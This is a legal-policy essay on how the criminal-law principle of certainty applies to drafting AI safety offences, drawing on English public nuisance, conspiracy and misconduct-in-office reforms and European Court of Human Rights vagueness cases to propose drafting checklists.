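# Statutory definitions of AI safety offences and the principle of certainty in criminal law

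## What certainty means in criminal law, and what an AI safety offence is

The principle of certainty requires a crime to be defined clearly enough for people to know in advance what would make them guilty. It is an old rule of English law, and it also follows from Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bars punishment for conduct that was not a crime when the defendant did it. English judges have mostly applied the principle to very old crimes, but it now also applies to the AI safety offences that legislators have begun to write. These are crimes of making, supplying, developing or running a dangerous AI system, or of defeating the oversight of one. The UK Parliament passed two in April 2026, both about image generators.

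### Where crimes come from and what they consist of

A statutory offence is defined in an Act of Parliament or in regulations, which a minister makes under a power in an Act and with less scrutiny than the Act received. A common law offence was defined by judges in decided cases, sometimes over centuries, so a lawyer has to read the cases to know what it covers. In England and Wales, theft is a statutory offence, while murder is still a common law offence.

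Public nuisance has been both a common law offence and a statutory one. Before 2022, a prosecutor charging a builder with public nuisance for leaving a pallet of bricks across the high street all morning would have had to use the common law offence. That offence began in the Middle Ages with blocked highways and then spread to other conduct. In *R (Respondent) v McCafferty and others (Appellants)*, a Supreme Court judgment on the modern offence, Lord Leggatt (2026) gives examples from the old cases, including keeping a dovecote, beating feathers in the street and being a common scold. Section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 abolished the common law offence and replaced it with one defined in statute.

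The conduct element of an offence is what the defendant must do or fail to do. Under section 78 it is an act, or a failure to do something the law requires, that causes or risks "serious harm" to the public or obstructs people in exercising a right that everyone has. Leaving the bricks in the road obstructs the public's right of way, so it satisfies the conduct element. The fault element is the state of mind or carelessness that the offence also requires. Under section 78 the builder must have intended the obstruction or been reckless about it. Recklessness means, roughly, that he saw the risk and unreasonably took it. If the pallet slid off his lorry without his noticing, he has not committed this crime, even though the street is just as blocked.

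Lawyers use three more terms when they argue about how clear an offence is. An open standard, such as "serious harm", is a test that leaves a judgement to the court. Section 78 narrows "serious harm" with a list, but the list includes "serious annoyance", and the court must still decide how much annoyance is serious. A bright line, such as a speed limit or a stated amount of computing power, requires measurement and little judgement. A reverse burden is a rule that makes the defendant prove a defence. Section 78 contains one, so the builder would have to prove that he had a reasonable excuse for the bricks.

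### Why a crime has to be certain

The first reason lawyers usually give for requiring certainty is fair warning. In *R v Rimmington*, decided by the House of Lords in 2005, one defendant had posted racially offensive material to a series of individuals. Another had posted salt to a friend as a joke, and the envelope leaked and set off a terrorism scare. Prosecutors had charged both with public nuisance. According to *Common Law – Public Nuisance – Extent*, a summary of the case, Lord Bingham held that a law can justify punishment only if its wording lets a person work out "what conduct is forbidden before he does it". He thought the standard definition of public nuisance met this test. He rejected the practice of stretching it to cover wrongs done to one person at a time, which no reader of that definition would have expected.

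Hardly anybody reads criminal statutes, so the warning they give is partly a fiction. This is less true for AI developers, because the large ones employ lawyers to read statutes before they release a product. An unclear offence will change what those lawyers advise even if no prosecutor ever uses it.

Certainty also limits police and prosecutors. When an offence is loosely defined, they decide in practice who is a criminal. One example is misconduct in public office, the common law offence for officials who abuse their position. Lepeuple (2026), in *Misconduct in public office*, describes wide criticism of the offence as vague and inconsistently applied, and notes that prosecutors have used it most often against junior officials rather than senior decision-makers. Vagueness may not explain this pattern, since a junior official's wrongdoing may be easier to prove, but a vague offence makes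 it hard to tell whether prosecutors chose their targets for a good reason.

In *Shaw v DPP* (1961), Lord Simonds spoke of a residual power in the courts to protect the moral welfare of the state. But in 1972 the House of Lords held in *Regina v Knuller (Publishing, Printing and Promotions) Ltd*, a case about contact advertisements in a magazine, that only an Act of Parliament could now create offences. *Rimmington* held that courts cannot abolish offences either. A badly drafted statute can unintentionally undermine this division of power between Parliament and the courts. If Parliament made it a crime to "release unsafe AI" and defined nothing further, it would create the offence in name only, and judges and juries would have to decide what it covered one defendant at a time.

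### What the Law Commission can and cannot do

Much of the modern criticism of vague common law offences comes from the Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends law reform for England and Wales. The Commission can recommend abolishing an offence, but it has no power to abolish one itself. Parliament does that, though people sometimes attribute the abolition to the Commission.

The Law Commission consists of a senior judge as chairman and four other commissioners. Section 3 of the *Law Commissions Act 1965* requires it to keep all the law under review "with a view to its systematic development and reform". That includes codifying the law, removing anomalies, repealing what is obsolete and generally simplifying the rest. The Commission can attach a draft Bill to its proposals. Section 3A, added later, requires the Lord Chancellor to report to Parliament every year on which proposals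 the government has carried out, what it plans for the others, and its reasons for any refusals. The Commission says in its *Implementation Table* that "only Parliament can change the law", and counts more than two-thirds of its law reform recommendations as implemented.

The remainder includes some of the offences that the Commission has criticised most. The Commission lists its 2015 report on public nuisance and outraging public decency as "implemented in part" because the 2022 Act replaced the first offence but left the second unchanged, as a common law offence. It gives the same status to its 2002 report on fraud. Parliament passed a Fraud Act in 2006 but kept conspiracy to defraud, a common law offence that the Commission had wanted to abolish.

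In 2020 the Law Commission recommended replacing the common law offence of misconduct in public office. In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) described the offence as hundreds of years old, with no statutory definition and a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and set out the government's plan to replace it with two statutory offences. The Bill that would do this went from the Commons to the Lords on 16 July 2026. Clause 17 would abolish the old offence in England and Wales, according to the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). On 26 November the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still showed the legislation as a Bill, so the common law offence remains in force.

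The Ministry of Justice says that the new offences replacing it should broadly replicate the old one without changing its scope, and that one of them, "seriously improper acts", is "intentionally broad". A definitive list of public offices will make it much clearer who can commit the crime, but will do little to clarify which acts are seriously improper. Drafters who move an offence into a statute can therefore resolve one kind of uncertainty and still leave another in place.

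### Four kinds of AI safety offence

AI safety offences differ most usefully in what they forbid, because that decides which words in the draft have to be precise.

- Some forbid a tool. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, and has a separate offence for generators of fake intimate images.
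- Some forbid a failure to prevent harm: a company that runs a chatbot would commit a crime by not taking "reasonable steps" to stop it from injuring the people who use it.
- Some forbid a capability, so that building the system is the crime whatever anybody does with it. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people at almost everything, is the obvious example.
- Some forbid defying a regulator, by disobeying its order or misleading it. For self-driving vehicles, the Law Commission recommended offences of misrepresenting or failing to disclose safety information, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed from that work.

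A ban on tools is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, an AI model that can be used for many tasks, lawful and unlawful, and was not built for any one of them. If the offence is failing to prevent harm, the parties will argue about how much prevention was enough. A ban on a capability needs a way to measure it, preferably before the system exists. An offence of disobeying a regulator can look clear in the Act but still leave a company unsure what it must do, if the regulator's order is vague.

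### Crimes and civil penalties

Most AI safety law creates no crimes. A crime is prosecuted and must be proved to the high criminal standard, and a conviction brings a criminal record and possibly prison. A civil or administrative penalty is a sum of money that a public authority imposes or asks a court to order, without a conviction. Both can apply to the same harm. Osborne Clarke explain that creating a fake intimate image of an adult, which is already a crime, becomes a "priority offence" for online platforms under the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Platforms must therefore take steps to keep such images from appearing. A platform that fails to do so ordinarily faces a regulator's fine rather than prosecution.

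California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and its penalties are civil. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and it has applied since January 2026. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, also relies on civil penalties and will take effect on 1 January 2027.

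The European Union's AI Act relies on administrative fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for practices the Act bans outright. Parts of the Act already apply. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 7 May the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to delay them and to add a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The agreement did not replace the fines with criminal penalties.

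This distinction matters when a drafter borrows regulatory wording for a criminal offence. A duty to publish an "adequate" safety framework may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a fine and the regulator will discuss beforehand what "adequate" means. The same wording is harder to defend if an engineer could go to prison for breaching the duty. A legislature cannot avoid the principle of certainty just by giving the punishment a milder name, because courts applying the European Convention consider a penalty's nature and severity as well as its label.

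### What a written definition settles

On 8 September 2022 six animal rights protesters blocked the entrance to a dairy works near Droitwich. Some chained themselves to temporary fencing and others glued themselves to the private road, and no vehicle could get in or out for about four hours. Prosecutors charged them under section 78, the new statutory offence of public nuisance. The prosecutors relied only on the branch of the offence that covers obstructing people in the exercise of "a right that may be exercised or enjoyed by the public at large", so they did not have to prove serious harm. They could also have used the other branch and argued that the blockade caused serious inconvenience, which counts as serious harm.

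The case then depended on the meaning of the word "right". The trial judge held that the public had no right to use a private road and stopped the case. The Court of Appeal disagreed. In its view, people exercise a right whenever they go somewhere open to the public at large, even a ticketed concert. The protesters' lawyers had conceded this, but the Supreme Court raised the point itself, rejected the concession and ordered acquittals in July 2026. Leggatt held that a landowner's permission is not a right, and that a crime that depended on exactly whom the owner had invited would rest on a distinction that was "uncertain, unstable and unsustainable".

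This wording was developed over more than a century. Sir James Fitzjames Stephen wrote an early version in 1877 and a longer, two-branch version in 1878. A royal commission produced a shorter two-branch definition in 1879, legislatures from Canada to Queensland enacted versions of that, and the Law Commission reworked the wording in 2015. Even so, the Law Commission thought the phrase would protect a general right of the public to go about its business without interference. Leggatt found that idea so wide and vague that the offence, read that way, would have failed the requirement of certainty.

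The statute did eventually help the protesters, because it gave the court a fixed text to interpret, and where a criminal provision can reasonably bear two meanings, the court must choose the one that favours the accused. But they got the benefit of that rule almost four years after the protest, too late to guide their conduct. Their conduct may still have been unlawful, since the Supreme Court pointed out that prosecutors could have charged aggravated trespass. "Right" is also an ordinary legal word that courts have interpreted for centuries. An AI safety offence will have to use words such as "capability", or "adapted" as applied to a model, which have no comparable history. Putting such an offence in a statute may therefore not make it clear, and each draft needs to be checked for this.

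## Drawing up a checklist from the Law Commission's objections

Between 1976 and 2020 the Law Commission recommended abolishing or replacing six common law offences: conspiracy to corrupt public morals, conspiracy to outrage public decency, conspiracy to defraud, public nuisance, outraging public decency and misconduct in public office. Parliament has so far fully abolished only public nuisance. The Commission found several of the six vague or hard to define, but it seldom responded by describing the conduct more narrowly. In 2015 it concentrated on the fault element, and in 2020 on who could commit the offence, who had to approve a prosecution and the maximum sentence. A drafter can learn both from its objections and from the cases where it accepted a broad offence.

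### Conspiracies to do something lawful

Before 1977, conspiracy was an agreement to do something unlawful, or to do something lawful in an unlawful way. "Unlawful" was used loosely and, according to the Law Commission's *Simplification of Criminal Law* (2015), included civil wrongs and acts contrary to public policy or good morals. Two people could therefore commit a crime by agreeing to do something that would not have been a crime if either had done it alone.

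Frederick Shaw, the defendant in *Shaw v DPP*, published the *Ladies' Directory*, a list of prostitutes' contact details. Prostitution was not a crime, but in 1961 the House of Lords upheld his conviction for conspiracy to corrupt public morals. The publishers in *Knuller* had printed advertisements from men who wanted to meet other men. Parliament had legalised private sex between men over 21 in 1967, but five years later the Lords upheld the publishers' conviction for conspiring to corrupt public morals. They overturned a second conviction, for conspiring to outrage public decency. Nobody could have learned from the 1967 Act that helping men to find lawful sex was a crime.

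The Lords were less accommodating in *Withers v DPP* (1974), where they held that there was no separate offence of conspiracy to effect a public mischief. Prosecutors had brought that charge against private investigators who tricked banks and government departments into giving them confidential information.

The Law Commission's *Report on Conspiracy and Criminal Law Reform* (1976) mainly recommended that conspiracy should be a crime only if the conspirators agree to do something that is itself a crime. A charge of conspiracy would then be only as clear as the crime they agreed to commit. The Commission also recommended abolishing conspiracy to corrupt public morals and conspiracy to outrage public decency, and replacing them with statutory offences where necessary. It accepted that abolishing a vague crime can leave a gap. After *Withers*, it thought, the law might no longer deal adequately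 with people who obtain information by deception or spread false alarms.

Parliament adopted the main rule in the Criminal Law Act 1977 but exempted the offences that most needed it. Section 5 kept conspiracy to defraud. It also kept conspiracies to corrupt public morals or outrage public decency, but only where the conduct would not be an offence if one person did it alone. The Law Commission later explained part of this as caution, because in 1977 lawyers could still argue that no general offence of outraging public decency existed, and abolishing the conspiracy might have left no offence in its place. By 2015 the Commission was satisfied that the general offence existed and that the conspiracy was therefore unnecessary, so it recommended abolition without replacement. Parliament has not acted on this recommendation.

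The Commission dealt with conspiracy to defraud in a separate report in 2002. People commit this offence by agreeing to use dishonesty to deprive someone of what is theirs or to injure their property rights. In the leading case, *Scott v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1974), the defendant had paid cinema staff to lend him films so that he could copy them. The Commission objected that the offence was too wide to give much guidance on the line between lawful business and fraud. It also repeated its 1976 objection that two people could commit a crime by agreeing to do something that one person could lawfully do alone.

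The Fraud Act 2006 enacted the specific offences that the Law Commission wanted in place of the old conspiracy offence. They include fraud by abuse of position, as the Commission noted in 2020, which applies to someone in a position where he "is expected to safeguard" another person's financial interests. The Act does not specify whose expectation counts. Ministers also kept the conspiracy offence, because prosecutors wanted a single charge that could show a jury the whole of a large fraud. The Attorney General issued guidance telling prosecutors to consider first whether a statutory offence would do. The guidance may well restrain prosecutors, but it does not change the definition of the conspiracy offence, and a defendant whose conduct fits that definition cannot argue in defence that a statutory charge would have been more suitable.

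### Public nuisance: broad conduct, stricter fault

Public nuisance raised a different difficulty, because a person could commit it alone and without meaning any harm. *Archbold*, the standard handbook for criminal lawyers, defined it as an act "not warranted by law", or a failure to perform a legal duty, that endangered "the life, health, property or comfort of the public" or obstructed people in exercising rights that everyone has.

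Prosecutors applied these words to many kinds of conduct. The Law Commission mentions hoax calls to the emergency services, persistent calls to a policewoman that were likely to disrupt her station's switchboard, a plot to switch off the lights at a Premiership football match, and gathering materials for a bomb factory. Later cases include jumping into a river during a boat race and sniffing glue in public.

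The fault element was negligence. A man named Shorrock let other people hold a party on his field, and they played loud music. The Court of Appeal held that he was guilty if he knew, or "ought to have known", of a real risk that the party would cause that sort of nuisance. An employer could be guilty even of a nuisance he had forbidden, as a court held in an 1866 case where a quarry owner's workmen had tipped slag into a river against his orders. Yet the maximum sentence was life imprisonment. The Commission pointed out that most crimes of comparable seriousness require intention or recklessness, and proposed to require one or the other here.

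The Law Commission also disliked the phrase "not warranted by law", which could be read to mean that the prosecution must show the act was illegal for some other reason. Canadian courts had read it that way. But blasting in a quarry can be a public nuisance even though it is not illegal in itself. The Commission thought the phrase should mean only that the defendant had no legitimate excuse.

John Spencer, a Cambridge law professor, argued in 1989 for abolishing the offence of public nuisance. He thought it was too vague and covered too many kinds of conduct to be one coherent crime. He also thought that specific offences already covered all or most of it. The Commission's survey partly supports his second point. Obstructing the highway is a separate offence, local councils have detailed powers over noise and smells, and several specialist regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive,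 told the Commission that they never prosecuted for public nuisance.

The Commission gave several reasons for keeping the offence. It said that nobody could fairly call public nuisance "formless and indefinite" since the *Rimmington* decision. It also said that people are inventive, so the law needs a general offence for harmful acts that no specific offence covers, and that the specific offences carry limited penalties, which may be too low for the worst cases. But the Commission also found that some prosecutions since *Rimmington*, especially over telephone calls, might be inconsistent with it, which weakens the first reason. The second reason supports flexibility at the expense of certainty, because an offence that Parliament keeps in reserve for acts nobody has thought of yet cannot describe those acts in advance.

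Only 13 people and organisations answered the Commission's consultation, and three of them addressed only outraging public decency. Of the other ten, five agreed with the proposals on public nuisance, the Crown Prosecution Service broadly supported them, and nobody objected. The ten included committees of the Bar Council and the Law Society, a police force, an association of council officials and a mental health charity, but no group that organised protests. Prosecutors have since used the statutory offence against protesters, as in the blockade near Droitwich. A government consulting on an AI safety offence could make the same mistake if it hears mainly from regulators and lawyers, because the developers and researchers whom the offence might cover are more likely to notice an unexpected reading of it.

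Section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 keeps the structure of the old definition.

| | Common law offence | Section 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Endangering the public's "life, health, property or comfort" | Causing or risking "serious harm": death, injury, disease, loss of or damage to property, or serious distress, annoyance, inconvenience or loss of amenity |
| Obstruction | Obstructing "rights common to all Her Majesty's subjects" | Obstructing "a right that may be exercised or enjoyed by the public at large" |
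| Fault | The defendant knew or ought to have known of the risk | The defendant intended the consequence or was reckless about it |
| Excuse | The act was "not warranted by law" | The defendant must prove a reasonable excuse |
| Maximum sentence | Life imprisonment | Ten years' imprisonment |

On this comparison, Parliament kept nearly all the breadth of the old offence. The word "serious" narrows it somewhat, since mere discomfort is no longer enough, but it qualifies only the last group of harms. Any personal injury or damage to property counts as "serious harm", however slight. The largest change is to the fault element, because someone in Shorrock's position who never thought about the noise would now be innocent.

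That change prevents the most unfair surprise, being guilty of a serious crime because of a risk one never noticed. It helps less when the defendant knows exactly what will happen. The organiser of a march may be certain that traffic will queue for an hour and still be unable to tell from section 78 whether that is a "serious inconvenience". The Commission's proposal would have helped the organiser a little by acquitting anyone whose conduct was reasonable in the circumstances as they knew or believed them to be, but Parliament left out the reference to the defendant's beliefs.

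### Outraging public decency

The Commission treated outraging public decency in much the same way in 2015. A person commits this offence by doing something lewd, obscene or disgusting enough to outrage minimum standards of decency, in a place open to the public or in public view, with at least two people present. The cases include digging up a corpse for dissection, exhibiting a sculpture with earrings made from freeze-dried human foetuses, and urinating on a war memorial.

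The jury applies the standards of its own time, so an old decision that certain conduct was outrageous does not bind a later court. The Commission thought, for example, that the advertisements in *Knuller* would almost certainly not count as outrageous now. The offence can therefore change with public opinion without new legislation, but the old cases may be little guide to what is criminal today.

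The offence requires a deliberate act but no other fault. In an 1844 case the court convicted two men who had gone to a private room in a pub and did not know that anyone could see them through the window. Prosecutors in a later case defended this strictness by arguing that otherwise a man could escape "by the very baseness of his own standards". The Law Commission's proposal would meet that argument by requiring the defendant to know about, or be reckless about, only the physical features that make the act obscene and the fact that the place is public. His own opinion on whether the act is obscene would remain irrelevant. The higher fault requirement would therefore protect people who are mistaken about the facts, but not people who misjudge what a jury will find outrageous.

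One of the Commission's proposals would have widened the offence by dropping the requirement that two other people be present. In *Rose v DPP* (2006), a couple who had oral sex in the foyer of a bank were not guilty because that requirement was not met. A bank official saw the act hours later on a security recording. About half of the 13 respondents agreed with the Commission's proposals on this offence, three wanted to restrict the offence further or abolish it, and one thought the proposals too narrow.

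Parliament has not enacted any of this. In 2019 it created a specific offence of "upskirting", taking pictures under someone's clothes without consent, which had been among the conduct most commonly prosecuted under the common law offence. The new offence is defined by what the defendant does with the camera and why, so the jury does not have to decide whether the public would feel outraged.

### Misconduct in public office and "seriously improper" acts

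In 2020 the Law Commission called misconduct in public office one of the most "notoriously difficult" offences to define. Since 2003 the courts have used a four-part test. The defendant must be a public officer acting as one, must wilfully neglect his duty or misconduct himself, must do so badly enough to abuse the public's trust, and must have no reasonable excuse. The test was clearer than what came before, but it did not settle who counts as a public officer or how bad an abuse of trust has to be.

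For a long time this hardly mattered, because prosecutors seldom used the offence. They brought fewer than ten cases a year in the early 2000s, but from 2006 they averaged more than 80. They also began to charge journalists with encouraging officials to leak information. Of the convictions that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption could identify from public sources, 92% were of junior and mid-level staff and 2% were of senior office holders. Many of the cases concerned sexual misconduct by police and prison officers.

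A royal commission under Lord Salmon considered a statute in 1976 and advised against it, observing that the boundaries of the public sector would "in the last resort, be arbitrary". The Law Commission disagreed and made 22 recommendations, including two new offences, a list of public offices, a rule that the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution, and maximum sentences of 10 to 14 years instead of life. It admitted that it had not won universal agreement, partly because people disagreed about how far certain kinds of misconduct belonged in the criminal law.

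The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which was still not law in late November, would do much of this. Its latest text dates from 21 October, according to the UK Parliament. Under the version Parliament published in July, the old offence would still apply to acts begun before the change, including those that continued afterwards. The UK government plans to review the new offences 12 months after the Bill becomes law.

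The first new offence in clause 13 of the July text applies where an office holder uses the office to obtain a benefit or cause someone a detriment, and knows or ought to know that this is "seriously improper". The clause defines that phrase circularly. An act is seriously improper if a reasonable person would consider it seriously improper, so the jury knows whose opinion to consult but has no description of the conduct. The jury must have regard to five matters, such as dishonesty, conflict of interest and damage to public confidence, and may add any others it thinks relevant. According to the explanatory notes from UK Parliament, the phrase should reflect the old test of abusing the public's trust, so the new words carry over much of the old uncertainty.

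The same Bill shows that a tighter definition was possible. Clause 12 creates an offence of misleading the public, which also depends on a "seriously improper" act, but it sets three minimum conditions for that phrase. The act must involve significant or repeated dishonesty about a matter of significant public concern, must cause or be capable of causing harm, and must depart significantly from the proper exercise of the defendant's functions. A reasonable person must also consider it seriously improper. The maximum sentence is two years under clause 12 and ten years under clause 13. Clause 13 has to cover more kinds of wrongdoing, which may explain its broader wording, but it is harder to see why the vaguer offence should carry the longer sentence.

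On fault, the Bill moves in the opposite direction from the reform of public nuisance. The common law required wilful misconduct. The Commission's version of the offence, which it called corruption in public office, required the defendant to have realised that a reasonable person would think his conduct seriously improper. Under the Bill, it is enough that he ought to have known. The government says it does not intend to widen the old offence, but this wording could do so. Clause 14, on breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury, has a similar problem. It covers an official who "knows, or ought to know" of the duty, but according to the UK Parliament notes, liability requires "an awareness" of it, which someone who only ought to know may lack.

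The Bill is clearer about who can commit the new offences, though its list of offices is not quite complete. A person outside the list can still count as an office holder if he works for a body that the state set up, ministers or the Crown make most of the appointments to it, and he exercises public functions. The judge uses a test from the common law to decide whether he exercises public functions. Ministers can also add to the list by regulations, which both Houses must approve. The Director's consent is a modest safeguard because, according to the notes, an ordinary prosecutor can give it on the Director's behalf.

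### Six questions for a draft

The Commission's objections can be used to test any new offence. An invented clause, carrying a maximum sentence of ten years, might read: "A person who supplies an AI system commits an offence if a reasonable person would consider the system dangerous."

1. What exactly must the defendant do or fail to do? "Supplies" is fairly clear, though it needs a rule for free downloads. "Dangerous" has the same fault as "seriously improper", because it hands the question to a reasonable person without saying what that person should look for. The drafter should name the harm and say how likely it must be.

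2. Who can commit the offence, and who can change the answer? The clause might cover the company that trained the model, the cloud provider that runs it and a student who posts a copy online. Within a company, it does not say whether the engineer, the director or only the company itself is liable. If ministers can extend the list by regulations, the drafter should say how far.

3. What must the defendant know or intend, and about which part of the offence? The clause is silent, so a court would have to decide whether an honest supplier of a system with a hidden defect is guilty. For a general-purpose model, intention may have to do most of the work. In 1976 the Law Commission recalled its earlier reasoning about people who possess things in order to damage property: a box of matches or a hammer will do, so the crime has to lie in what the owner means to do with it.

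4. Which existing offences cover the same conduct, and what would this one add? Spencer's challenge to public nuisance applies to any general offence. A drafter should be able to describe a realistic case that no current offence reaches, or reaches only with too low a penalty.

5. Would the offence be acceptable if prosecutors charged everyone whom the words cover? Almost any capable AI system is dangerous in somebody's hands, so the invented clause would depend on prosecutors to leave most suppliers alone. Guidance and consent requirements can reduce the number of bad prosecutions, but they do not tell a supplier in advance whether he is committing a crime.

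6. Does the maximum sentence suit the mildest conduct covered as well as the worst? In 1976 the Law Commission set its maximum penalties partly by imagining the worst possible example of each offence. If the offence is very broad, that method exposes people at the mild end to a sentence meant for somebody else. One remedy is to split the offence, as the Crown Prosecution Service suggested for public nuisance: a serious crime for people who intend the harm or knowingly risk it, and a lesser one, for magistrates to try, for those who fail to see an obvious risk.

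## Checking a draft against the courts' test for vagueness

A draft can do badly on all six of these questions and still be lawful, because a court decides only whether the offence was clear enough for the defendant to be convicted of it, not whether it is well made by the Law Commission's standards. Most of the case law on this comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies Article 7. English judges follow its decisions and say that the common law always required much the same.

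The usual starting point is *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979). English courts had banned the newspaper from publishing an article about the drug thalidomide because it might prejudice pending lawsuits and so be a contempt of court. Judges had never precisely defined contempt. The Strasbourg Court held that the law must let people foresee the consequences of what they do, with legal advice if necessary, "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances". It thought that complete certainty was unattainable and that seeking it would probably make the law too rigid. The law of contempt passed this test, but the newspaper won because the ban restricted free speech more than was necessary. In *Misra & Anor, R v* (2004), the Court of Appeal adopted the same passage and described the requirement as "sufficient rather than absolute certainty".

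A drafter can draw four questions from the later cases, although judges do not present them as a list and often combine the first two.

1. Does the wording have a settled core, meaning a range of cases that it plainly covers?
2. Could the defendant, with legal advice, have foreseen a conviction?
3. Does the wording restrain the people who enforce it, or does it leave them to decide what is criminal?
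4. If judges have developed the offence, have they done so gradually and in keeping with its essence?

### A settled core

In 1986 Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, visited the home of a Greek Orthodox cantor's wife and talked to her about religion. Greek courts convicted him of proselytism, which a statute from the 1930s defined loosely, with a non-exhaustive list of examples. In *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993) the Strasbourg Court found no breach of Article 7, because a settled body of published Greek decisions had clarified the definition. Kokkinakis still won, because the Greek courts had not shown that he used improper means and his conviction therefore breached his freedom of religion.

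Until courts have decided cases on a new AI safety offence, the Act has to supply the core by itself.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) says that a provision may have grey areas if it is "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases". A drafter could test this by listing twenty real AI products and asking several lawyers which of them the draft covers. The draft will probably pass if the lawyers disagree about two products, but probably not if they disagree about twelve, because it would then be unclear in most of the cases tested.

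### What a lawyer could have foreseen

In *Cantoni v France* (1996), the Strasbourg Court upheld a French supermarket manager's conviction for selling products such as vitamin C and antiseptics. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicinal products, and the Court upheld the conviction even though French courts disagreed about whether some of these products were medicinal. It expected professionals to take special care in assessing the legal risks of their work, and thought a lawyer would have told the manager that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

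The Court has reached similar conclusions about a seller of food supplements containing a banned additive, a family lawyer who arranged adoptions without authorisation, and the directors of a company that printed an unapproved phrase on cigarette packets. It did the same for Greenpeace activists who entered a military area in Greenland, so the reasoning also applies outside business.

This part of the test is generous to the state because a real risk of prosecution is much less than a probable conviction. A lawyer can warn of that risk under almost any loosely worded offence, and vaguer wording makes the warning easier to give. Taken alone, the *Cantoni* reasoning would let a legislature satisfy Article 7 by making people afraid of prosecution, so the other questions in the test have to prevent that.

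### Words that restrain the people who enforce them

Joseph Hashman and Wanda Harrup disrupted a fox hunt in 1993 by blowing a hunting horn and shouting at the hounds, respectively. They had not breached the peace, but a court ordered them to be of good behaviour for a year or lose £100 each, because they had behaved *contra bonos mores*. English law defined this as conduct that most contemporary citizens would think "wrong rather than right". In *Hashman and Harrup v United Kingdom* (1999) the Strasbourg Court held that this was too vague to count as law. It contrasted the phrase, which did not describe the conduct at all, with offences that describe conduct by its effects, such as causing annoyance. The protesters therefore could not tell what they had to stop doing.

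The applicants relied on freedom of expression rather than Article 7 because they had not been convicted of a crime, but the Court applied the same standard of foreseeability. The distinction it drew is useful to a drafter, because "dangerous" at least refers to an effect, while "irresponsible" and "improper" express only other people's disapproval.

A statute can also fail because of how courts interpret it. Jaak Liivik, who ran Estonia's privatisation agency, was convicted by the Estonian courts of misusing his position. They relied partly on the risk of loss to the state and partly on "moral damage" to its interests. In *Liivik v Estonia* (2009), the Strasbourg Court found a breach of Article 7 because these criteria were too vague for him to have foreseen his conviction. An AI safety offence that punishes creating a risk, before anyone has been hurt, may cause the same problem unless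 it specifies what kind of risk counts.

Some offences refer the reader to another document, such as a regulator's code. The European Court of Human Rights accepts this if a person who reads both texts together, with advice, can tell what is criminal. The safest method is to state the elements of the offence in the provision that creates it and to make the reference to the other document explicit. That document must not widen the offence.

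### Gradual development by judges

For more than two centuries English lawyers accepted that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. From 1949 judges made exceptions, for example where a court had ordered the couple to separate, and in 1991 the House of Lords abandoned the rule. Two men who had attacked their wives in 1989 and 1990 complained that the change made them criminals retrospectively. In *SW v United Kingdom* and *CR v United Kingdom* (1995) the Strasbourg Court rejected both complaints. It held that a lawyer could have foreseen the end of the rule from the growing exceptions, and that the change was consistent with the essence of rape, which is sex without consent.

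Few people regret the outcome, but the barrister and former MP Sir Ivan Lawrence criticised the reasoning in *Punishment Without Law*. He argued that the courts were using foreseeability to defeat the rule against retrospective punishment, and that only Parliament should have changed the law. His criticism is fair for 1989, when a careful lawyer would have said that the husband's immunity was shrinking but still existed. The Court's approach has nonetheless lasted. ECBA (2025), an association of European criminal lawyers, accepted in a submission to the Court that judges can apply even a first ruling on a point to the defendant in that case if the ruling was foreseeable and consistent with the essence of the offence.

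By contrast, in 2015 the Strasbourg Court found that Italy had breached Article 7 by convicting Bruno Contrada, a senior police and intelligence official, of assisting the mafia from outside between 1979 and 1988. Italian judges had developed that offence themselves and did not settle its existence until 1994.

Judges can be faithful to the essence of an offence only if it has one. Rape does, since most people can say what is wrong with it. But if a statute made it a crime to supply an "unsafe" AI system, a court faced with a new kind of system would have little basis for deciding whether it was applying the offence or enlarging it.

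### Hate mail and an envelope of salt

In the leading English decision, *Rimmington*, the judges were stricter than *Cantoni* would require. Anthony Rimmington sent 538 packages of hate mail, according to *R v Rimmington* (2019), a summary for law students. Prosecutors charged him with public nuisance, and courts had already treated two men as guilty of that offence for making obscene telephone calls. According to *Common Law*, Norbury had made 605 calls to 494 women in Norfolk, and Johnson had made hundreds to at least 13 women. A lawyer who knew these cases would have told Rimmington to expect a conviction.

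The House of Lords, in *Regina v Rimmington; Regina v Goldstein* (2005), decided otherwise, holding that public nuisance required a common injury, suffered by the public or a section of it together. Lady Hale said it was "not permissible to multiply separate instances of harm" and call them a common injury. Lord Bingham accepted that judges could extend an old offence case by case, but not "with one large leap". The telephone cases had looked like small steps, but they lacked a common injury, the one feature that made public nuisance a distinct crime. The Law Commission later explained that the Lords thought including such cases would make the offence indistinguishable from public mischief, which they had already refused to recognise in *Withers*.

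The other defendant, Harry Goldstein, was a kosher butcher who owed a friend money. In October 2001, when fears of anthrax attacks were widespread, he posted the friend a cheque for £6,600 with a little salt in the envelope, as a joke about the age of the debt. The salt leaked over a postman, and more than 100 workers had to leave the Wembley sorting office, as The Independent's *Anthrax hoaxer is spared jail* reported. A jury convicted Goldstein of public nuisance. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and thought that "a citizen, appropriately advised" could have foreseen it. The Lords overturned the conviction because even the low fault requirement of the time was not met. Goldstein should perhaps have known that spilled salt would cause alarm, but he had no reason to think the envelope would leak.

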